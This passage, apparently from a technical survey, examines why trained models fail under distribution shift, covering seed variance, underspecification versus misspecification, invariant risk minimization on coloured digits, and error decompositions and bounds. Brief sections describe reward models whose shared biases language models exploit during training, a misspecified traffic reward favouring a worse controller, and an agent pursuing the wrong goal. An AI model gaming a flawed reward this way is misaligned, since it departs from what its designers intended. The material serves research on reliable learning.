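Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds give to each next word. Among larger models, these probabilities diverged early in training and then slowly converged again, but among smaller models they never reconverged. The models agreed least on rare words and content words. One would expect this from underspecification, since the training data constrain a model least where there are fewest examples.

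These comparisons mostly use ordinary benchmarks, which may not involve much of a shift. Yang and Park (2026) built a shift into their experiment in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*. They pretrained 278 small language models on statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them, without giving the cities' coordinates. They then fine-tuned each model to give the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In each fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them, but the stress test mixed the two groups.

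The models' final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of one another. After fine-tuning, the median model got 89 per cent of held-out questions right when the cities came from one group. With mixed groups, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent. Pretraining loss was little help in finding the good models. Only 15 of the 278 exceeded 30 per cent accuracy with mixed groups, and only two of those were among the 27 with the lowest loss. Changing the fine-tuning seed usually made much less difference than changing the pretraining seed.

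Yang and Park traced the difference to how each model represents the cities internally. Pushing the internal activations of two poor models towards those of a good one raised their accuracy on mixed groups to 27 and 28 per cent. Training the poor models to copy the good one's outputs on the pretraining text made the outputs more alike but did not change generalization. So even close agreement on the training distribution did not determine how the models behaved outside it. The world of cities is artificial, but transferring representations also worked in language models with 160 million and 410 million parameters trained on ordinary text.

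Reward models, which score a language model's answers by how likely people are to prefer them, also disagree with one another under a shift. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 of them for each task and size, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning runs each. The standard deviation of held-out accuracy was between 0.3 and 1.2 points, depending on the task and size. But when a reward model picked the best of several answers, reward models from other pretraining runs scored its choice much lower than it did. The gap remained at 3 billion parameters, the largest size in the experiment. The gap matters in practice because developers train language models to earn high scores from a reward model, and that training moves the answers further from the data on which the reward model learned. The reward models disagreed more as this training went on.

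*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) also found large differences among ten reward models that shared a pretrained network and differed only in their final layer, which had about 2,000 weights. But fitting a single layer to preferences normally has one best solution, so some of the variation may reflect unfinished training.

Comparing two methods therefore requires more than one run of each. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* adds the variance between seeds to a statistical test for medical-imaging models and finds that one model must then beat another by a larger margin to be judged better.

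### A drop that every run shares

The main objection to the evidence from seeds is that the runs differ by much less than their accuracy falls. On ObjectNet, ResNet-50 gets 25.9 per cent of images right, 50 points below its ImageNet score, but the standard deviation between copies is only 0.2 points. If the accuracies follow a roughly normal distribution, the best of the 50 copies would be about half a point above the average. Even on pixelated images, where the seed matters most, the best copy would get only about 25 per cent right. Picking the best seed would recover about a tenth of the loss on pixelated images and about a hundredth of the loss on ObjectNet. (ObjectNet shares only 113 categories with ImageNet, so the 50-point drop is approximate.)

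Seed variation therefore explains little of these drops. Underspecification could still explain much more of them, because the spread between runs does not measure a bias that all runs share. With such a bias, every run picks the same wrong predictor, as the two-feature learner does whenever its weights start at zero.

The disagreement figures in D'Amour and colleagues suggest that the copies do share many of their mistakes. A typical pair of ResNet-50 copies gives different answers on 50.9 per cent of ObjectNet images and the same answer on the other 49.1 per cent. Both copies can be right on at most about 25.9 per cent, so they give the same wrong answer on at least 23 per cent, even with a thousand categories to choose from. This minimum is also about 23 per cent for BiT on ObjectNet, but only about 8 per cent for ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images.

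Two copies with almost the same score also disagree on half the images, so equal accuracy does not mean equal behaviour. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) measured both kinds of variation in fine-tuned language models, and gives the example of two models that are each 60 per cent accurate but share only 20 per cent of their predictions.

Eisenstein and colleagues found a bias that several reward models shared and that the training data do not explain. When they trained language models to earn high scores from reward models, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about half under three of five reward models and under the average of all five. Lists made up only about 8 per cent of both the answers people had preferred and those they had rejected. A reward model that ignored list format would presumably have fitted the preferences just as well, yet averaging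 the five models, which had different pretraining seeds, did not remove the bias. The researchers suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way far from the training data.

Training may also be able to find good predictors, but too rarely for them to turn up in a few runs. In the experiment with cities, 216 of the 278 models failed in much the same way, and only 15 exceeded 30 per cent. A researcher who had trained only ten models would have had a 57 per cent chance of missing all 15, and might have concluded that this kind of network cannot do the task.

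The model class may also contain good predictors that the training procedure would not reach with any seed. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) calls the models that retraining produces the empirical Rashomon set, to distinguish them from the full set. Researchers can look for more members of the full set by altering a trained network's weights directly, or by switching off some of its units at random, as in *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024). A better sample of the set can only raise the estimate of how much its members disagree. D'Amour and colleagues accept that their method underestimates the problem for this reason, and they expect that varying other arbitrary choices, such as the optimization algorithm or the learning rate, would reveal a much larger set.

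Underspecification could therefore explain a uniform drop, but so could misspecification. If no setting of ResNet-50's weights could recognize objects in unusual positions, its copies would also fail together and share many of their mistakes. BiT's 52 per cent does not rule this out, because BiT is a larger network that learned from many more images. Retraining ResNet-50 on photographs like those in ObjectNet would be a more direct test of whether any setting of its weights can recognize such objects.

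A large spread between runs on a stress test is therefore good evidence that the training data and procedure did not determine the model's behaviour on that test. It doesn't show that any run found a good predictor. For example, all 50 copies of ResNet-50 perform poorly on pixelated images. A small spread can occur when the model class contains no good function, when it contains one that training never selects, or when the training data favour a different predictor.

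## The view that the training data favours the wrong predictor

Sometimes a good predictor would have fitted the training data worse than the one that training returned, whereas underspecification assumes that it would have fitted equally well. This can happen when a feature predicts the label so well in training that any predictor that ignores it makes more mistakes there, even though ignoring it would be right in deployment. In this case, called structural conflict, the model class contains a good predictor and training finds the optimum, but the optimum is a different predictor. D'Amour and colleagues call such failures structural failure modes and present underspecification as a supplement to this common explanation.

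### Ink around a mole

Supporters of this view cite an example from dermatology, where doctors often mark suspicious moles with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested a melanoma classifier approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 images. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions with and without ink, then cropped the ink out of the marked images. Of the 107 benign moles, the classifier wrongly flagged 17 without ink, 58 with ink and 3 after cropping. It caught 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink, and all 23 in the other two sets.

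D'Amour and colleagues point out that a doctor's decision to mark a lesion may have drawn on information that the image lacks. The patient's history could be an example. In that case, the predictor that does best on the training distribution has to use the ink. In deployment, the classifier is supposed to help with the diagnosis, so it can't rely on a doctor having already made one. A missing mark also misleads the classifier, because in training it meant that a doctor had seen nothing suspicious.

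The experiment shows that the classifier relied on ink, but not that it needed ink to fit the training data. With the ink cropped out, it classified 127 of the 130 lesions correctly, so ink could have improved its accuracy only slightly. If the training images were as easy to classify without ink, a classifier that ignored ink would have fitted them almost as well, and the failure would be closer to underspecification. Retraining the classifier on cropped images would help to settle this, because its held-out accuracy should fall if there is a structural conflict.

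### Coloured digits

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built a dataset in which the conflict is certain. They took images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and labelled the digits 0 to 4 as 0 and the digits 5 to 9 as 1. They flipped a random quarter of the labels, then coloured each digit red or green according to its final label, with a share of exceptions that depended on the environment, meaning a set of data collected under one set of conditions. The share was 20 per cent in the first training environment, 10 per cent in the second and 90 per cent in the test environment.

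Shape does not indicate which labels were flipped, so even a predictor that recognises every digit is right only 75 per cent of the time. With equal amounts of data from the two training environments, colour predicts the label correctly 85 per cent of the time. When shape and colour disagree, the label matches the colour in about 65 per cent of cases. The most accurate predictor on the training distribution therefore always follows colour.

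| Predictor | Accuracy in training environments (%) | Accuracy in test environment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Network with ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Network that sees only greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Colour alone (calculated) | 85 | 10 |
| Shape alone, at best (calculated) | 75 | 75 |

The ordinary network's training accuracy of 87.4 per cent is higher than any predictor's expected accuracy on new examples from the training environments, so the network has presumably memorized some of the flipped labels. More data of the same kind would make memorizing harder, and the network's decisions would come closer to depending on colour alone. Its test accuracy would then fall from 17 per cent towards 10.

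A network that takes colour images could add up its colour channels and compute whatever the greyscale network computes, so the hypothesis class isn't the problem. Ordinary training does not return that function because it is more than ten percentage points less accurate on the training data than one that uses colour.

The conflict depends on the noise in the labels. If Arjovsky and colleagues had flipped fewer than 15 per cent of the labels, shape would have predicted them more accurately than colour in training, though colour would still have improved the network's probabilities. With no flipped labels, shape would have predicted every label correctly. D'Amour and colleagues argue that many perception tasks are like this, because the relevant part of the input determines the label with high certainty. A predictor that ignores the shortcut then does no worse in training, so the problem is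 underspecification.

### What distinguishes a conflict

Structural conflict implies that all well-trained networks fail in the same way, because they all approach the same optimum. But a shared failure can have other causes.

A more informative test is to remove the suspected feature and retrain. Removing colour from the digits lowers accuracy in the training environments and raises it in the test environment, as expected from a conflict. Removing the time of day from the kidney-injury model did not change held-out accuracy, which suggests underspecification.

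A function class that is too small can also produce a conflict, as with the straight lines fitted to x², but a larger class solves that problem. It would not help with the coloured digits, because the relation between the whole image and its label changes. A red 3 usually has the label 1 in training and the label 0 in the test environment, so even a learner that could choose from all possible functions would use colour to predict the label.

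### Looking for relations that stay constant

Arjovsky and colleagues propose keeping data from different environments separate and looking for relations that hold equally in all of them. If 80 per cent of cows in one country's photographs stand on grass and 90 per cent in another's, that difference, which pooling the photographs would hide, is a sign that grass is not part of what makes something a cow.

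Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for an internal representation of the input on which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. The practical version minimizes, summed over the training environments e,

R_e(Φ) + λ·(dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²

where Φ is the network's output, R_e is its error in environment e, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative is zero if scaling all the outputs slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. Larger outputs express more confidence. A predictor that goes by colour should be 80 per cent confident in the first environment and 90 per cent in the second, so no single scale suits both and it pays a penalty. One that goes by shape should be 75 per cent confident in both. On the coloured digits, IRM reached 70.8 per cent in training and 66.9 per cent in the test environment.

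Invariant risk minimisation works only if the shortcut varies between environments while the wanted relation stays the same. The model class must also be large enough to contain a useful invariant predictor. If the truth is y = x², the inputs are centred on zero and the class contains only multiples of x, the only invariant predictor is the one that always returns zero. Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear problems, but it requires more environments as the number of features grows. They have no such proof for nonlinear networks, although two environments were enough in their experiment with digits.

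Later evaluations of IRM were mostly less favourable. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, compared methods for handling new environments on seven datasets. Both had worked on IRM, yet they found that carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the specialized methods. *Spawrious* (2023) objects that, apart from the coloured digits, these datasets contain no explicit shortcut between environment and label. If so, they hardly test whether a method can avoid relying on such shortcuts, which is what IRM was designed to do.

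But IRM also failed on variants of the coloured digits. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) gave each label two colours, in the ratio 60 to 40 in one training environment and 40 to 60 in the other. IRM did no better than ordinary training, while a network trained on greyscale images worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) found that the practical version of IRM failed most clearly when colour was the stable feature and shape the unstable one.

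The choice of data may matter more than the method. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) added an extra environment to the coloured digits. Existing methods still did much worse in the reversed test environment than in other environments when the colours in the added environment mostly followed the usual pattern. The gap was much smaller when most of the colours in the added environment were also reversed.

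Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, report better results for IRM on text. They used book reviews, news articles and film plots, and created shortcuts in three ways. In one, they inserted a word that matched the label in 70 per cent of texts in one training environment and 90 per cent in the other. They then trained a single layer on top of a fixed language model, with and without the IRM penalty, and tested it on texts in which the shortcut was reversed. In all nine combinations of text type and shortcut, the IRM penalty lowered accuracy in the training domain (by 2.2 to 11.7 points) and raised it on the reversed texts (by 6.9 to 58.1 points). One would expect structural conflict to produce this consistent loss in the training domain.

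But Grunenwald and colleagues chose the shortcuts and arranged the environments to expose them. Earlier work that they review found little benefit from treating natural genres of text as environments, and more when researchers built environments to differ in a known bias. IRM therefore seems to work best for developers who already suspect a particular shortcut, and some of them could simply remove it, as with the colour of the digits. Developers also need to know roughly what their problem is to choose among remedies. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, found that the best methods on one benchmark did poorly on another, and advise developers to use the benchmark most similar to their own problem.

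### Trade-offs in real data

It is less clear how often conflicts occur in data not designed to contain them. Several large comparisons found that models with higher accuracy in the training domain usually also do better after a shift, and one reported no trade-offs. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) argue in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that such studies missed trade-offs because they sampled too narrow a range of models.

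Teney and colleagues' main experiment uses Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images for detecting cancer, with test images from a hospital absent from training. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, using ten more seeds and stopping after one to ten passes through the data. For nearly all the networks, the classifiers with higher accuracy in the training domain had lower accuracy at the new hospital. The differences in training-domain accuracy were small, so they also trained 24,000 classifiers with a method that pushes the classifiers to rely on different features. As training-domain accuracy increased among these, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell.

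They then plotted only the ordinary classifiers trained for ten passes, pooling all the pretraining seeds. The trade-off disappeared. These classifiers had nearly equal accuracy on the training domain but widely varying accuracy at the new hospital, which is the usual sign of underspecification. Comparing fully trained networks can therefore miss a trade-off that is visible during training.

Teney and colleagues found trade-offs of varying strength in four of five other datasets. They call the cause "misspecification", but in the terms used here it is structural conflict, because the class contained predictors that did better in deployment. They say it is hard to estimate how common such cases are. They also note that the best published methods for Camelyon17, which add knowledge about the task, beat both the highest training-domain accuracy and the highest new-hospital accuracy in their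 experiment. The trade-off among the classifiers they trained therefore need not hold for every predictor one could build for these images.

A linear example from Arjovsky and colleagues shows how large the trade-off between training and deployment error can be. Suppose x₁ has variance 10, y is x₁ plus noise of variance 10, and x₂ is y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear predictor in training is (x₁ + 10x₂)/11, with a mean squared error of about 0.9, while x₁ alone has an error of 10. If x₂ is stuck at zero in deployment, the combined predictor's error rises to about 18, while the error of x₁ alone stays at 10. Teney and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions and with a large enough shift, adding another feature like x₂ always lowers training-domain error and raises deployment error. For regression with a penalty on large weights, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional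 Regression* (2025) similarly finds that learning a spurious feature can reduce error on held-out data from the training distribution, but not on data where that feature varies independently of the one that matters.

More recent evidence from large models is harder to interpret. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two vision-language models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on sets of images and varied the share in which a spurious feature misleads models. As that share rose, both models did better on misleading images of kinds they had not been trained on, and worse on ordinary images. Dropping a shortcut that helps with ordinary images would have this effect, but so might fine-tuning on fewer ordinary images.

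### Rewards that pay for the wrong behaviour

Spurious correlations also occur in reinforcement learning, as *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) notes, but even without them, a badly chosen reward creates a conflict between the training objective and the designers' goal. Suppose the designers of a traffic controller want to minimize m + 2h, where m is the average commute in minutes and h measures how harshly cars accelerate, but the reward mistakenly penalizes m + h/2. A smooth controller with m = 20 and h = 2 scores 24 on the intended measure and receives a penalty of 21. A rougher one with m = 16 and h = 6 scores 28 on the intended measure but receives a penalty of only 19, so training favours it.

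As with the coloured digits, the class contains the better option, but training works as intended and favours another. Longer training will not fix this, and separately trained agents will tend to share the fault. It is therefore wrong to call this misspecification of the hypothesis class, and doing so could lead developers to enlarge the class. If the larger class included a controller with m = 15 and h = 7, training would favour that controller, which has a penalty of 18.5 and a true cost of 29. Realizability doesn't help either, because an agent with a perfect model of the traffic would make the same choice.

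The analogy with the digits is imperfect, because the colour predictor does well until the environment changes, whereas the rough controller already behaves wrongly in training. Designers could notice this by watching the traffic, but not by checking the reward. The remedy is to correct the reward, which would not help the agent that heads for the end of the level instead of the coin, because its reward was already right.

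## How the error in a new setting divides into parts

A single failure can involve misspecification, underspecification and structural conflict at once. Learning theory's standard division of a predictor's error covers only one data distribution and leaves out the choice among predictors that fit equally well. Extending the division to deployment assigns part of the error to each explanation, although the size of each part depends on how one defines the hypothesis class.

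### The classical decomposition

Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare four functions. The best possible function of any kind is f*, and the best function in the class F is f_F. The function in F with the lowest error on the n training examples is f_n. The training program itself returns f, usually because it stops before it reaches that minimum. If R_P(f) is the expected error of f on the training distribution P, then

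R_P(f) − R_P(f*) = [R_P(f_F) − R_P(f*)] + [R_P(f_n) − R_P(f_F)] + [R_P(f) − R_P(f_n)]

The brackets on the right are the approximation error (the class is too small), the estimation error (there are too few examples) and the optimization error (training did not reach the minimum). Bottou and Bousquet average each over random training sets. A larger class usually lowers the approximation error but raises the estimation error, which more examples would lower. If computing time is scarcer than data, accepting some optimization error can reduce the total error, because training can then use more examples.

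The approximation, estimation and optimization errors are all measured on P. Bottou and Bousquet assume for simplicity that the best functions are unique. This assumption is harmless on a single distribution because functions that tie for best have the same error there, but they can have different errors in deployment. In the two-feature example, every predictor a·x₁ + (1 − a)·x₂ has zero error on P. All three errors are therefore zero for any a that training returns, while the deployment error is 0 at a = 1 and 4 at a = 0.

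### Three gaps in deployment

To cover a change of setting, let D be the deployment distribution, R_D(f) the expected error of f on it, and R_D* the lowest error that any function could have on it. N is the near-optimal set, with errors on P within a margin ε of the lowest in F. The following division is not a standard result but an arrangement made to compare the explanations:

R_D(f) − R_D* = [R_D(f) − min_N R_D] + [min_N R_D − min_F R_D] + [min_F R_D − R_D*]

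Here min_N R_D is the lowest deployment error of any function in N, and min_F R_D is the lowest of any function in F. The equation always holds because the intermediate terms cancel. The brackets are, in order:

- the selection error, which is the cost of returning f when N contained something better
- the conflict gap, which is the cost of requiring a near-optimal fit to the training distribution
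- the approximation gap, which is the error that remains even with the best function in the class

Estimation and optimization error still matter, because their sum is the amount by which f's error on P exceeds the lowest error achievable in F. If that sum is at most ε, f belongs to N.

With a margin of zero, the examples from the beginning divide as follows.

| Predictor returned | Selection error | Conflict gap | Approximation gap |
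|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, a = 0.9 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Two features, a = 0.1 | 3.24 | 0 | 0 |
| Straight line, y = x − 1/6 | 0 | 17.33 | 0.006 |

The straight line is a clear case of misspecification, yet its approximation gap is only 1/180, because the line y = 5x − 37/6 fits almost perfectly between 2 and 3. The class looks large enough for deployment alone, but no single line fits both the training and deployment ranges well, and the resulting error appears as conflict. Measuring misspecification by the approximation gap alone would miss more than 99.9 per cent of it.

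The sizes of the conflict gap and the selection error also depend on the margin. A margin of 1/180 includes lines with up to twice the lowest training error. The lowest deployment error among these lines is about 13.3, so about 4.1 moves from the conflict gap to the selection error. A margin wide enough to include y = 5x − 37/6 would turn the whole conflict gap into selection error. One reasonable margin is the largest difference in training-distribution error that the developers would ignore in practice.

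The choice of D can also distort the result. In the test environment of the coloured digits, the most accurate predictor reverses the colour rule and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. A predictor that follows colour is wrong 90 per cent of the time, so the conflict gap is 80 points. But the designers want a predictor that follows shape, which is wrong 25 per cent of the time, so 15 of the 80 points are the difference between that predictor and the one that reverses the colour rule. If colour were unrelated to the label in D, the shape predictor would be the most accurate and the conflict gap would be 25 points.

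The published quantity closest to this division is the weak modulus of transfer. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) defines it as the largest excess deployment error of any function in N, compared with the best in F. It is the sum of selection error and conflict for the worst function that training might return. For the straight line it is 17.33, and for the two features it is 4 if a must lie between 0 and 1. These figures do not show that one learner needs a larger class and the other needs more informative data. Hanneke and Kpotufe also find that, in some problems with spurious features, a few labelled deployment examples can rule out the bad members of N while the larger training set narrows down the rest, so the two datasets together do better than either alone.

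### When the conflict gap vanishes

If the true function is in the class and the relation between input and label does not change, there is no conflict gap. Suppose F contains f₀, which gives the average label for each input, and this average is the same in training and deployment. For squared error,

R_P(f) = V_P + E_P[(f(x) − f₀(x))²]

R_D(f) = V_D + E_D[(f(x) − f₀(x))²]

where E_P and E_D are averages over the two distributions, and V_P and V_D measure the scatter of labels around f₀, which no predictor can remove. Choosing f = f₀ makes the last term zero in both equations. So f₀ has the lowest possible error on P, which puts it in N for any margin, and its error on D is R_D*. The best of N and the best of F therefore both reach R_D*. The conflict and approximation gaps are zero, and any excess error that remains is selection error. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the matching argument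 for log loss and credits the original analysis to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's work of 2000.

More data of the same kind can sometimes remove this selection error. If no input is more than C times as frequent in deployment as in training, every function in N has an excess deployment error of at most C·ε, and ε can shrink as the data grow. In the two-feature example, no such C exists because inputs with x₂ = −x₁ never occur in training.

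Overlap between the inputs is not always necessary, though, and the guarantee from Ge and colleagues does not require a finite C. Suppose a learner fits a quadratic to n noisy values of x², with x between 0 and 1 and noise variance σ². Its expected excess error is about 3σ²/n on that range and about 3,171σ²/n for x between 2 and 3. The shift multiplies the error by about a thousand, but the error still falls to zero as n grows, unlike in the two-feature example.

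The same proof shows that if the input-label relation stays the same and there is a conflict gap, the class must be misspecified. *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* (Wen, Yu and Greiner, 2014) recounts how the econometrician Halbert White used similar reasoning in 1981 to detect misspecification. Under White's assumptions, if the class contains the truth, reweighting the examples does not change the fit in the limit of unlimited data. For x², the best line has a slope of 0.5 on the lower half of the training range and 1.5 on the upper half, so a developer could discover the misspecification without any deployment data. The same check would not reveal a problem with the two-feature learner, because the features stay equal however the examples are weighted.

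Wen and colleagues identify a weaker condition, pointwise domination, in which one function in the class has the lowest expected loss at every input. That function is then best in the class for any input distribution, so the conflict gap is zero even if the class is misspecified. They say that real data almost never meet this condition. Their test compares the ordinary fit with one that minimizes the worst loss over a chosen set of shifts. If the ordinary fit has a higher worst-case loss, no function in the class is best under all of those shifts.

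A conflict gap can arise even when the class contains a function that is nearly right everywhere, as in the two-function example from Amortila and colleagues. If that function is never off by more than η, ordinary fitting can still return another whose squared error in deployment is almost C·η². With the earlier figures (η = 0.1 and C = 25), about 0.24 of the deployment error is conflict if the margin is zero. If the margin is just wide enough to admit both functions, the same 0.24 counts as selection error.

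They also give a remedy, disagreement-based regression, that uses no information about D. It compares functions in pairs, using only the training inputs where the two predictions differ by more than a threshold, and picks the function that does best in its worst comparison. Tiny advantages elsewhere then cannot make up for a function's large errors in one region. With enough data, the deployment error stays proportional to η², whatever the value of C. A different rule for choosing among functions can therefore sometimes close a conflict gap, which a more thorough search for the lowest training error cannot do. It would not help in the straight-line example, because no line is close to x² on both stretches.

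### A bound on the deployment error

The best-known theoretical result on errors after a shift divides them differently. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved that for any classifier h in F that sorts inputs into two classes,

R_D(h) ≤ R_P(h) + d/2 + λ

Two classifiers in F disagree at some rate in training and at some rate in deployment. The largest difference between these two rates, over all pairs in F, is d/2. The joint error λ is the lowest sum R_P + R_D that any single classifier in F achieves.

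To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. The error of h in deployment is at most the error of h* there plus the share of deployment inputs on which h and h* disagree. That share is at most d/2 higher than the corresponding share in training. In training, h and h* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so they disagree on at most R_P(h) + R_P(h*) of the inputs. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

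In principle, developers can estimate d without deployment labels by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The more easily it separates them, the larger d is. They cannot estimate λ that way, because it depends on the labels in D. Ben-David and colleagues warn that if λ is large, no classifier does well in both settings, so developers cannot expect to find a good classifier for deployment by minimizing training error.

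The disagreement term roughly corresponds to the worst possible selection error. In a classification version of the two-feature example, one classifier returns the sign of x₁, which is the true label, and another returns the sign of x₂. They never disagree in training and always disagree in deployment, so d/2 = 1. Both have zero training error, and λ = 0, so the bound on deployment error is 1 for both. The classifier that uses x₂ reaches this bound because it is always wrong in deployment, but the bound is useless for the classifier that uses x₁, which is always right.

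The joint error λ roughly corresponds to the conflict and approximation gaps combined, but this match is looser. The theorem does not cover squared error, but one can still calculate λ for the straight lines, which gives 61/90, or about 0.68, far below the conflict gap of 17.33. The line that achieves this, y = 3x − 7/6, has 61 times the lowest training error, so ordinary training would not return it. The bound does not require h* to be in N, so most of the conflict gap would have to appear in the disagreement term.

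The joint error λ also includes noise, which the three gaps leave out. For the coloured digits, λ is 50 per cent, all of it from the flipped labels, which make the shape predictor wrong a quarter of the time in each setting. In *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation*, Wang and Mao (2024) prove a newer bound of the same form and note that λ can be very pessimistic when the relation between input and label changes. They point out that one can instead apply each setting's best labelling rule to the other setting and use the smaller of the two errors in place of λ. For the coloured digits, that error would be larger than λ, at 85 per cent.

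Another weakness is that d covers every pair of classifiers in F, including ones that no training run would return. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Long and colleagues, 2020) restricts the comparison to classifiers with training error of at most r, and proves that the bound still holds if r is greater than λ. Suppose each input is a number, the label depends on whether it is below 0.5, and F contains every threshold and its reverse. The training inputs lie between 0.45 and 0.55, and the deployment inputs between 0 and 1. The original d/2 is 0.9, which suggests a dangerous shift. The restricted version is zero for any r below 1/4, because a threshold with low error on inputs this close to 0.5 has even lower error over the whole range.

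Swapping the two ranges leaves d/2 at 0.9 but raises the restricted term to 0.36 at r = 0.02, because a small mistake about the threshold now matters more in deployment than in training. The restricted term is therefore a better guide to selection error than d/2, since its set of classifiers closely resembles N. However, r has to exceed λ, so when the settings conflict strongly, the set has to include classifiers that fit the training data badly.

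*(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) reports that earlier bounds for deep networks were often too loose to be useful. Its method keeps the trained network fixed and trains a second one to maximize how much more the two disagree on deployment data than on training data. This gave informative and valid bounds on a wide range of benchmarks. But *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and Liu, 2025) proved that the training objectives then in use can fail to find this maximum. Missing it makes the estimated error bound too low, so the paper proposes a corrected objective.

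### What counts as the class

All three gaps depend on F, which could include every function the architecture can express, only those gradient descent can reach, or only those with non-negligible prior weight. (The alignment researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Evan Hubinger also discuss prior weight in an exchange about realizability.) One could therefore argue that the dispute between misspecification and underspecification is only about how to define F.

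In the two-feature example, gradient descent from zero returns a = 1/2, with a deployment error of 1. A Bayesian learner that averages over its hypotheses does the same if its prior for each weight is an independent normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Under that prior, the density at the true predictor, a = 1, is about one 72-billionth of the density at a = 1/2, and data with x₁ = x₂ never change that ratio. The table shows how this error divides under each definition, counting prior weight as negligible if the density is less than a thousandth of that at a = 1/2.

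| What counts as the class | Values of a | Selection error | Approximation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the architecture expresses | Any | 1 | 0 |
| Functions with non-negligible prior weight | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.775 | 0.225 |
| What gradient descent reaches from zero | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

The failure is underspecification in the top row and misspecification in the bottom row, though the predictor and its error are the same in both. D'Amour and colleagues' definition of underspecification is similarly ambiguous, because it refers to the predictors that a training procedure "could return". If the starting weights are always zero, the procedure can return only one predictor and is not underspecified, but it is underspecified if "could" also covers other starting weights.

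The choice of F can also move a failure into the conflict gap. Suppose a network can express x², but its training program finds only straight lines and returns y = x − 1/6. If F is everything the network can express and the margin is at least 1/180, the whole deployment error of 17.34 is selection error. With the same F and a smaller margin, the line falls outside N, and the failure starts as an optimization error of 1/180. If F contains only the lines that training can reach, 17.33 of the error is conflict, caused by misspecification.

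Even with a single definition, the diagnosis can change with the size of the network. *Limits of Model Selection under Transfer Learning* (Hanneke, Kpotufe and Mahdaviyeh, 2023) constructs classification problems for two-layer networks in which the predictor that is best in training does better in deployment as the network gets wider. But choosing a predictor that is almost as good in training can become riskier. Compared with the best predictor in training, one with extra training error t has extra deployment error of at most a constant times t^(1/ρ), and ρ can rise with width. Ignoring the constant, an extra training error of 1 per cent allows an extra deployment error of 1 per cent when ρ = 1, 10 per cent when ρ = 2 and 32 per cent when ρ = 4. Widening the network can therefore reduce conflict while making selection riskier. The paper also proves that no procedure can, in general, use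 the data alone to find the width that transfers best.

The deflationary view is right about the names, but the remedies do not depend on them. Under all three definitions, the two-feature learner needs more informative data, not a larger architecture. Counting only the functions that gradient descent reaches can make a class look too small when the data are at fault, because which functions it reaches depends on the training data. A more useful definition includes every function that the same architecture and training method would find with some feasible dataset. The two-feature class then contains a = 1, so the learner's failure is a selection error. If a network finds only straight lines even with many examples between 0 and 3, its class still lacks x². Developers can check which case they have by training the same network on data from both settings.

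## Did the class contain a good predictor?

Misspecification and underspecification differ on whether any choice of weights would have made the network do well in both training and deployment. The most direct test is to retrain the network with some data from deployment included.

### Adding data from the new setting

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as a change of hospital or country. On four of them, it compares two networks with the same architecture. One learned only from the original training data, and the other learned from the same data with some of it replaced by examples from the new setting. Both were tested on further examples from the new setting.

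Using the same test data for both networks matters because the new setting may be harder. For instance, wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and densely packed heads are harder to pick out, whichever fields a network was trained on.

| Task | Original data only | With data from the new setting |
|---|---|---|
| Finding heads of wheat in another continent's fields (accuracy, %) | 49.6 | 63.3 |
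| Classifying land use in later satellite images (accuracy in the worst region, %) | 32.3 | 48.6 |
| Identifying the altered gene in images of cells from new batches (accuracy, %) | 29.9 | 39.8 |
| Estimating wealth from satellite images of other countries (correlation, worse of urban and rural) | 0.45 | 0.60 |

In all four cases, the class contained a better predictor than the one ordinary training returned. On the wheat images, the network trained on the original data is 50.4 points short of perfect accuracy. The limits of the class can explain at most 36.7 of those points, because the same architecture reached 63.3 per cent with the new data. It's unclear how many of those 36.7 points they explain, since noisy labels or too few examples would also lower accuracy.

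A good score in the new setting doesn't rule out misspecification. For example, a straight line can fit x² in either setting alone, but not in both at once. One therefore has to check whether the retrained network still does well on the old data. The table gives the errors for the earlier examples before and after retraining with unlimited data, half of it from each setting.

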